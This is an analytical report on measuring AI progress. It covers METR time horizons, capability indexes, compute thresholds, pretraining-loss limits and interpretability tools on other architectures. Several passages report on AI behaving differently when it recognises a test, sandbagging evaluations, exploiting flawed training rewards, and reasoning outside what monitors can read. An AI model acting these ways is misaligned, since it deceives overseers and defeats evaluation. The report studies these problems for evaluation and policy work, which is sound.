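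METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that same month. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days. Such a result is of little use for judging whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend or behind it.

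To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, a suite needs tasks the model can't do, and none of METR's tasks took people more than 30 hours.

Near this ceiling, small decisions about the analysis have large effects. When METR changed the results of Opus 4.6, the best model of early 2026, so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthened the estimated horizon. METR also removed the tasks that are publicly available, about 15% of the suite, in case models had seen them during training. This made little difference for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning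 research problems, on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

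Longer tasks would raise the limit of what a suite can measure, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, so will the cost of timing people on the same number of tasks at the frontier.

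METR extended its measurements in November 2026, in the update in which Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

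These additions address a problem that longer programming tasks alone would not solve. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Evaluators prefer the same kind of task because it is easy to score and works on any model. A suite made only of such tasks therefore tests models on the kind of work that training improves most. Open-ended tasks correct for this, but somebody has to judge the results, so the suite loses the automatic scoring that made it so portable.

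### Joining old benchmarks to new ones

Replacing a benchmark when it becomes too easy creates another problem, because a score of 40% on the new one can't be compared directly with 95% on the old one. Epoch AI's capability index deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

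score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*[*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)], where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

An invented example shows how the link works. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Four models, P to S, appeared in that order:

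| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50% | Not run | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | Not run | 73% | 4 |

The old test gives the capabilities of P, Q and R. Q and R also took the new test, and their two scores determine its two unknowns, a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. S's score on the new test then puts its capability at 4. S would have scored about 98% on the old test, only three points above R, and P would have scored about 5% on the new one, so neither test alone could have compared P and S well.

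The link is only as accurate as the scores of the models that took both tests. Suppose the evaluators used a poor prompt when they gave Q and R the new test, and a better one would have raised their scores to 50% and 73%. The new test's true difficulty would then be 2, and S's score of 73% would put it at 3. The mistake would carry over to every later model measured only on the new test.

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to keep enough overlap. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5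 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

Some benchmarks link older models to newer ones better than others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, first fits ten anchor benchmarks. Only these ten both connected older models with newer ones and still separated recent models from one another.

The method also requires old models that still run. When METR moved to its larger suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the harness that handles tools, so METR had to attach their old results to the new series. If a new kind of system couldn't be run on the old tests and the old models couldn't be run on the new ones, there would be no statistical way to link their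 results. Keeping a few old models available for testing is an inexpensive precaution, though only the developer can do this for closed models.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on a capability index predicted the logarithm of its METR time horizon fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.85. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's own estimates were 138 minutes with its original suite and 214 with the larger one. But the index represents a model's abilities with a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge can't capture them fully. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted there. The companies that make these models use broadly similar methods, so a system built on other principles could well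 have more uneven abilities that a single score wouldn't show.

### When an unchanged test changes its meaning

The tasks in behavioural tests have mostly worked on new kinds of systems without modification, as optimists about transfer expect. The harnesses that run the tasks have needed modest changes, and the meaning of the scores has changed the most.

METR's move from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect shows how much the harness can matter. METR ran five models through both on the same tasks and compared their 50% time horizons.

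| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The differences between the time horizons measured with Vivaria and Inspect are small compared with the confidence intervals. But a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did score higher with Vivaria, and METR concludes that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times with Inspect. The results on the larger suite are more reassuring, since the two harnesses gave horizons within three minutes of each other for all three models METR tried.

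Evaluators have to choose between testing every model the same way and adapting the setup to bring out each model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body on its members' practices, recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model in a comparison. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, and picks and adjusts a harness to suit it. Identical prompts could make an unfamiliar kind of system look weaker than it is. Tailored prompts avoid this, but the score then partly reflects the testers' effort. The Forum also notes that a new ability, such as extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if the model looks less capable on traditional benchmarks.

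Evidence also suggests that test scores don't consistently track performance on other work. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the capability index with internal data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from extending the conversion formula to models too strong for METR's tasks, and the companies' internal work is naturally messier than a benchmark. But even if the true ratios were a third of Naam's, anyone using the index to predict how much research a model could take over would be badly misled.

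A measure can also fail because people change how they use AI. In a randomised trial by METR, early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up that suggested newer models speed developers up. But some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make it faster. Others now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR therefore considers the trial's method unreliable, a problem caused by the success of agents and unrelated to the models' architecture.

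Test recognition is the hardest of these problems to fix. METR reports that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and that they can and do choose to behave better in tests. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised a test without saying so 6.5% of the time, while it said so 1.1% of the time. An evaluator who read only the model's output would have missed most of these cases.

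The effect of a model recognising that it is being tested depends on what the test is for. A model can't solve a hard problem just by recognising a test, so a success still shows that it has the ability, unless it cheated. A failure is weaker evidence, because a capable model could underperform on purpose. METR has been improving the monitors it uses to catch this. Tests of how a model tends to behave are affected most, because refraining from sabotage when it knows that people are watching is weak evidence of what it would do otherwise.

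METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but it isn't sure they are feasible. It is also exploring probes and monitors of written reasoning that could detect when a model has recognised a test. These might restore some confidence in behavioural results, but probes depend on the model's internal design, and monitors depend on the model reasoning in readable words. An evaluator who adopts them might therefore have to rebuild the validity check for each new system, even though the black-box test itself runs on any system.

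## What reasoning models did to compute thresholds and other measures of progress

Lawmakers and researchers chose their measures of AI progress before anyone had released a reasoning model. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, they could see what happened to those measures as developers changed how they built models. This natural experiment is flawed because data, algorithms and budgets were changing at the same time. Still, progress over the same two years looked very different depending on whether it was measured by training compute, pretraining loss or capability tests.

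### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler had good reasons to recommend training compute in 2024. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, says that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. More pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model, so one number described nearly the whole process. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that a threshold let governments focus on the few frontier models and leave most of the industry alone.

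The EU set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26. Laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned within months of o1's release that such laws mostly relied on AI becoming more capable through larger-scale pretraining. By then, major companies were already turning to other methods.

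### Large gains from little extra training

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 77% at its highest inference setting. On the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%.

Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The pretraining losses OpenAI has since published fit the first part of that guess, because they are practically the same for both models. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would barely have raised the scores.

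A compute threshold would barely reflect the gains from reasoning training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and another 10% for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the finished model may be far better at science and mathematics than the pretrained one.

In a second example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used more reinforcement learning. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition exam rose from about 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of this training, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

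However, reinforcement learning doesn't always bring such large improvements for so little compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pretraining for Grok 4 in 2025. Ord estimates that this stage took roughly 10^26 operations and thinks it brought no significant improvement. A regulator who followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining would have ignored a stage as large as the whole threshold in California's law. Counting the stage in full would have overstated its effect. Because the improvement per operation varies so much, regulators can't correct the measure by multiplying reinforcement learning operations by a fixed factor.

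Some of the compute behind a model may not appear in its total. When a small student model is distilled from a larger teacher, regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers also use existing models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

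Epoch AI distinguishes improvements in pretraining algorithms from the new stages that developers keep adding. Lawmakers could account for the improvements by lowering the threshold from time to time. The new stages are harder to account for, because nobody has a good understanding of how much capability each one brings per operation or how the stages affect one another.

### Buying capability after training

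Inference compute causes a different problem, because users can increase it long after training ends. Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute.

If that rate held for two orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^25 operations and run with 100 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26 to 10^27. The estimate deserves limited weight, though. It comes from work published in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. They are also largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

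A user might use 1,000 times as much compute on a difficult proof as on an easy question. The compute used in training is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of what the model can do for someone with a large budget. It is a better measure of what the model can do across a large number of tasks, because if every task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many.

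A company that wanted to replace thousands of workers with a model that reasons at length would need an enormous number of chips. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might need only a few very good answers, and could get them from a smaller model by paying for more inference. A training threshold therefore gives regulators a worse guide to the danger of biological weapons than to the danger of mass job replacement.

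Developers can also use inference compute during training by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best work and training the next model on it. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have done this with o1's outputs when it made o3. This training builds into the new model abilities that first took a lot of inference compute, so it can use them with little. Ord expects governments to know less about the most capable systems as a result, since a company could use a powerful model internally for some time without releasing it.

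### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Even with no change in the stages of training, better algorithms would gradually make a fixed threshold obsolete. If a capability takes *N* operations today and algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years it takes

*N*/*g*^*t*.

Ho and colleagues estimated that *g* was about 6. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. At the lower figure of 2.8 that DeepMind's researchers used, the same drop takes about 27 months. On either estimate, a model that required 10^26 operations at the start of 2024 would have required fewer than 10^25 by mid-2026.

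A compute threshold meant to cover models at a fixed level of capability must keep falling. But one meant to cover only the leading models might have to rise, because companies have been spending more on each generation. Legislators who set a single threshold often want it to serve both purposes.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Kaplan and McCandlish, many took considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, backslashN (2026) points to McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not lower the total by leaving out the later stages of training.

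The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov's figures are guesses based partly on Anthropic's prices. If they are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the very largest models but misses strong models that are slightly smaller.

The missed models matter for enforcing an international agreement by monitoring large clusters of chips. About 41,000 NVIDIA A100 chips running at their rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 4,100 chips in the same time, and that many are much easier to hide. The thread's participants worry that covert projects could be easier than some plans for such an agreement assume. How worrying that is depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities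 require, which nobody has measured.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the pace of its internal research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one run.

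Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that change would offset about 15 months of progress. It would help in the short run, but lawmakers would soon have to decide again whether to lower the threshold.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first shared limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.

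Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though nobody knows what those capabilities would be. A model in that range would assign correct fragments a geometric mean probability of about 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732, or about 48%.

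Loss has advantages as a measure. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and models don't reach a maximum score as they do on many benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is still relatively easy. It reflects how well a model learned, so it captures improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses.

Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used to show this, whose capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

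| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models also became more capable without a fall in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

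In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most it can do. A low loss is evidence that a developer can make a strong model from that base, but a higher loss is not evidence that the finished model will be weak.

Loss tracks capability better across Anthropic's recent models than this exchange suggests. 机器之心 gives both the loss and the capability index for seven of them, four released and three internal, all from the second half of 2026 or shortly before. Ranking them by loss puts 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as ranking them by capability. Loss should work best in a case like this, because the models came from one company over a few months and presumably had fairly similar later training.

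Even among these models, a given fall in loss didn't bring a fixed gain in capability. The index rose by 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, when the loss fell by 0.002, but by only 2 points between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, when the loss fell three times as much.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each has its own way of splitting text into tokens, the fragments that models read. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would fall inside Pachocki's range although it is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would be unfair to Anthropic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that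 such an adjustment would not be hard. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which they don't do now.

### How a developer could get around the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their pretraining loss to stay within a limit without weakening the finished model. Developers normally reduce how much they adjust the weights towards the end of pretraining, and altering that schedule can leave the loss higher. They could also add a second training objective, or switch to a diffusion model that doesn't train on ordinary next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so developers lose almost nothing by raising it. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

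Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could get around a perplexity limit. The developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Loss is an average of logarithms, so the model's loss becomes infinite if it gives even one correct token containing Z a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in method. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

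Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer can move work into distillation or other stages that regulators don't count. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model would be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, apart from deliberate sabotage of a particular test set. Neither side has tried the limit in practice. Loss figures would probably be more trustworthy if companies shared them only for information than if the figures could halt their work.

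Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

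Kaplan supports this argument with automated alignment audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining scored better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its low score may only reflect better behaviour when it recognises a test. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning while holding the base model fixed, which the argument requires. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

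Pachocki worries about the opposite, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without words. Kaplan accepts the risk but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. A limit on pretraining could therefore make AI safer in one respect and less safe in another, and the published data don't show which effect is larger.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit. They argue that even a temporary delay provides more time, and that developers could improve a flawed standard once they had one. But they think a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than pretraining, because existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and progress could then be very fast if the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries.

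Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would have caught the rise from GPT-4o to o3, but they would depend on tests that go out of date. It is also harder to decide from several measurements whether a company should be stopped than to compare one number with a limit.

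### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

The dispute became more urgent because loss had started falling much faster. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models made since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these results, excluding the one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

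OpenAI would take about a year and a half to get from its November model to the upper end of Pachocki's range at the older rate, and about 11 weeks at the newer rate.

机器之心 reports that METR's analysis puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times but finds no comparable acceleration in the capability index, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is improving seven times as fast overall. The relationship between loss and capability apparently changed when reasoning models arrived and again in 2026.

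The loss figures also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI held out only a small amount of data and that it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, though, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

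Measured progress also depends on the choice of test material. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says some pretraining gains may come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a model trained on more code could improve faster on this test than on other kinds of text.

Anthropic's results give a rough check on whether the acceleration is real. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the internal model of November 2026, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one probably exaggerates the recent rate a little. The faster decline at a second company makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration is entirely an artefact, but Anthropic's smaller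 increase is a reason not to treat sevenfold as the general rate.

OpenAI's earlier results explain why some observers thought pretraining was finished. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. Caputo and Ord, both writing during those years, took seriously the possibility that pretraining was reaching its limits. Anyone who had stopped tracking loss as a result would have missed the change in 2026. It therefore makes sense to keep recording an old measure for a while after a new method arrives, even if the measure no longer justifies decisions by itself.

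### What each measure is still good for

Capability tests showed the arrival of reasoning models most clearly. The best score on the capability index began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration of about 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well several curves fit four measures of capability, and found clear acceleration in three of the measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

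These tests didn't require a theory of why the models had improved, but developers can't measure a finished model's abilities until training ends, and by then employees may already be using it. Compute thresholds remain useful because developers still know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing at the developers that spend the most. Anthropic's disclosure makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

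A first filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, so it doesn't have to predict capability accurately. Testing a harmless model above the threshold does far less damage than could follow from leaving a dangerous model below it untested. If a closer look costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* whenever the model is dangerous, it is worth taking when the chance of danger is above *c*/*L*. With invented figures of $2 million for testing and $10 billion for the harm, that chance is 1 in 5,000. This favours a low threshold and quick, cheap tests for the models just above it.

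Lowering the compute threshold won't catch a small model distilled from a dangerous one, or a modest model run with a huge inference budget. Those cases need a second trigger, such as the size of the company or the results of capability tests. Epoch AI suggests that regulators consider rules for whole organisations, which would depend less on how operations are counted.

| Measure | Earliest point at which a developer knows it | Best use now | Main blind spots |
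| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, from the planned run | Choosing models for a closer look | Efficient algorithms, distillation, inference |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Early warning, and comparing models with similar later training | Reinforcement learning, inference, differences between companies' tests |
| Capability index | After reinforcement learning | Comparing finished models | Abilities outside its benchmarks, and models that outsiders can't test |

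Outsiders' limited access to models restricts all of these uses. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The public learned of that gap only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic had also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public configuration. Regulators who rely on capability scores therefore need the right to test unreleased models, or at least to see how the developer tested them.

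## Experiments moving interpretability tools to other architectures

Regulators can use training compute, pretraining loss or a capability score without knowing how a network works inside. Interpretability tools do depend on those inner workings, because they read particular numbers inside the network. But their durability is unusually easy to test, because a researcher can apply a tool made for transformers to a network of another design and measure how much worse it performs. Since 2024, several teams have done this with recurrent networks, hybrids, diffusion models and a model with recurrent depth. The methods mostly worked after modest changes, but the teams nearly always had to train the tools afresh, and most of the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

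### How the tools work and what they need

Most interpretability tools read the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer adds to. A layer that receives the list *h* computes an update *F*(*h*) and passes on *h* + *F*(*h*). Mamba and many other alternatives to the transformer keep the same running sum. Many tools depend more on this sum than on whether the layers contain attention.

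A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects false answers, a researcher collects answers known to be true or false, runs the model on them and saves the activations at one layer. Training then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for false answers and low for true ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples, preferably of a different kind. A probe can run on a new architecture if there is a fixed place to read from, a simple classifier can pick up the information there, and somebody has labelled examples.

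Sparse decomposition doesn't need labels in advance. Its usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation list *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_E *x* + *b*_E)

*x̂* = *W*_D *f* + *b*_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁,

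which penalises both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. A person or a language model then labels the features. The method needs a large supply of activations of the same shape. It also needs the model to represent concepts as directions that add together, with only a few in use at a time. And it can find only what passes through the place it reads.

The newest tools translate activations into text. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations, which requires a set of questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by using two models that start as copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description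 of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the second copy is necessary because nobody can check directly whether a description matches what an activation encodes. The researchers instead judge a description by how well the second copy can reconstruct the activation from it.

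The researchers first train the copies on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

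The descriptions also include made-up details. The tool usually gets a passage's theme right, but for a passage about a dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. This worked about half the time.

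To work on a new architecture, this kind of tool needs a model that can take an activation as input and generate text. A copy of a language model can do both, but a copy of a system that doesn't use language couldn't generate text, so researchers would have to train a separate language model to describe that system's activations. The copy used for reconstruction also keeps only the layers up to the one under study, so in a model with recurrent depth, researchers would have to choose a pass as well as a layer.

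### Probes and steering on recurrent networks

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first broad test of whether interpretability tools built for transformers work on other architectures. It covered Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks that compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. The fairest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text.

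In the probe experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A successful probe would identify the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

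| Probing method | Mamba | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The transformer's score of 0.71 for contrast pairs is the average of the eleven task scores in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.52, which would make Mamba's advantage look much larger than it was.

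The probes worked as well on Mamba as on the transformer, but they were not very reliable on either. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on the easiest task and close to 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks, and the transformer's results followed the same pattern. The task therefore affected the probes' performance far more than the architecture did. A detector for unusual activity, built from the same probes, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

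Paulo and colleagues also tried steering. They averaged the difference between a model's activations when it chose an answer showing some behaviour and when it chose the opposite, then added that difference to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and it hardly affected flattery or refusals in either. Steering the recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have, also worked, but combining the two methods added little.

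A lens decodes a model's provisional prediction of the next word from one of its middle layers. The simplest kind, the logit lens, feeds the layer's activations straight into the model's last step, which converts numbers to words. On Mamba's early layers, it returned the word the model had just been given. Mamba uses the same table to turn words into numbers and numbers back into words, so an activation that has barely changed decodes to the input word. This shared table, not the recurrent design, changed what the lens's output meant, and the lens gave no error. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, did better on every recurrent model tested, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

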